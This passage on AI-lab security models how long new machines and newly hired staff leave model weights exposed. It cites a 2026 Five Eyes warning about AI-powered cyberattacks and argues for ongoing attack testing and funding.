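
$$U = a \times w$$

If a lab replaces all its systems over three years, and protection arrives two months after each system starts, about 5.6 per cent of its systems are exposed at any given time. Even that share is too much, because the least protected copy of the weights determines the lab's security level. The lab can reach zero only by cutting the delay, $w$, to zero, which means keeping the weights off every new machine until its protections work.

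The formula also applies to staff turnover. If a fifth of the staff with access to the weights leave each year and their replacements wait 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, then at any given time 13 per cent of the posts are empty or filled by someone without clearance. A lab can hire and vet a few people in advance, if the vetting process allows it.

Changes in attackers are harder to track because the lab can't see them. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That would include RAND's 2024 estimates of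 what each attacker can do, which still determine which measures belong to each level.

A lab therefore needs to repeat its attack tests with the newest models and reassess which methods criminals can now use. It also has to keep funding this work after the main programme ends, which Google failed to do for a time with its move to zero trust.
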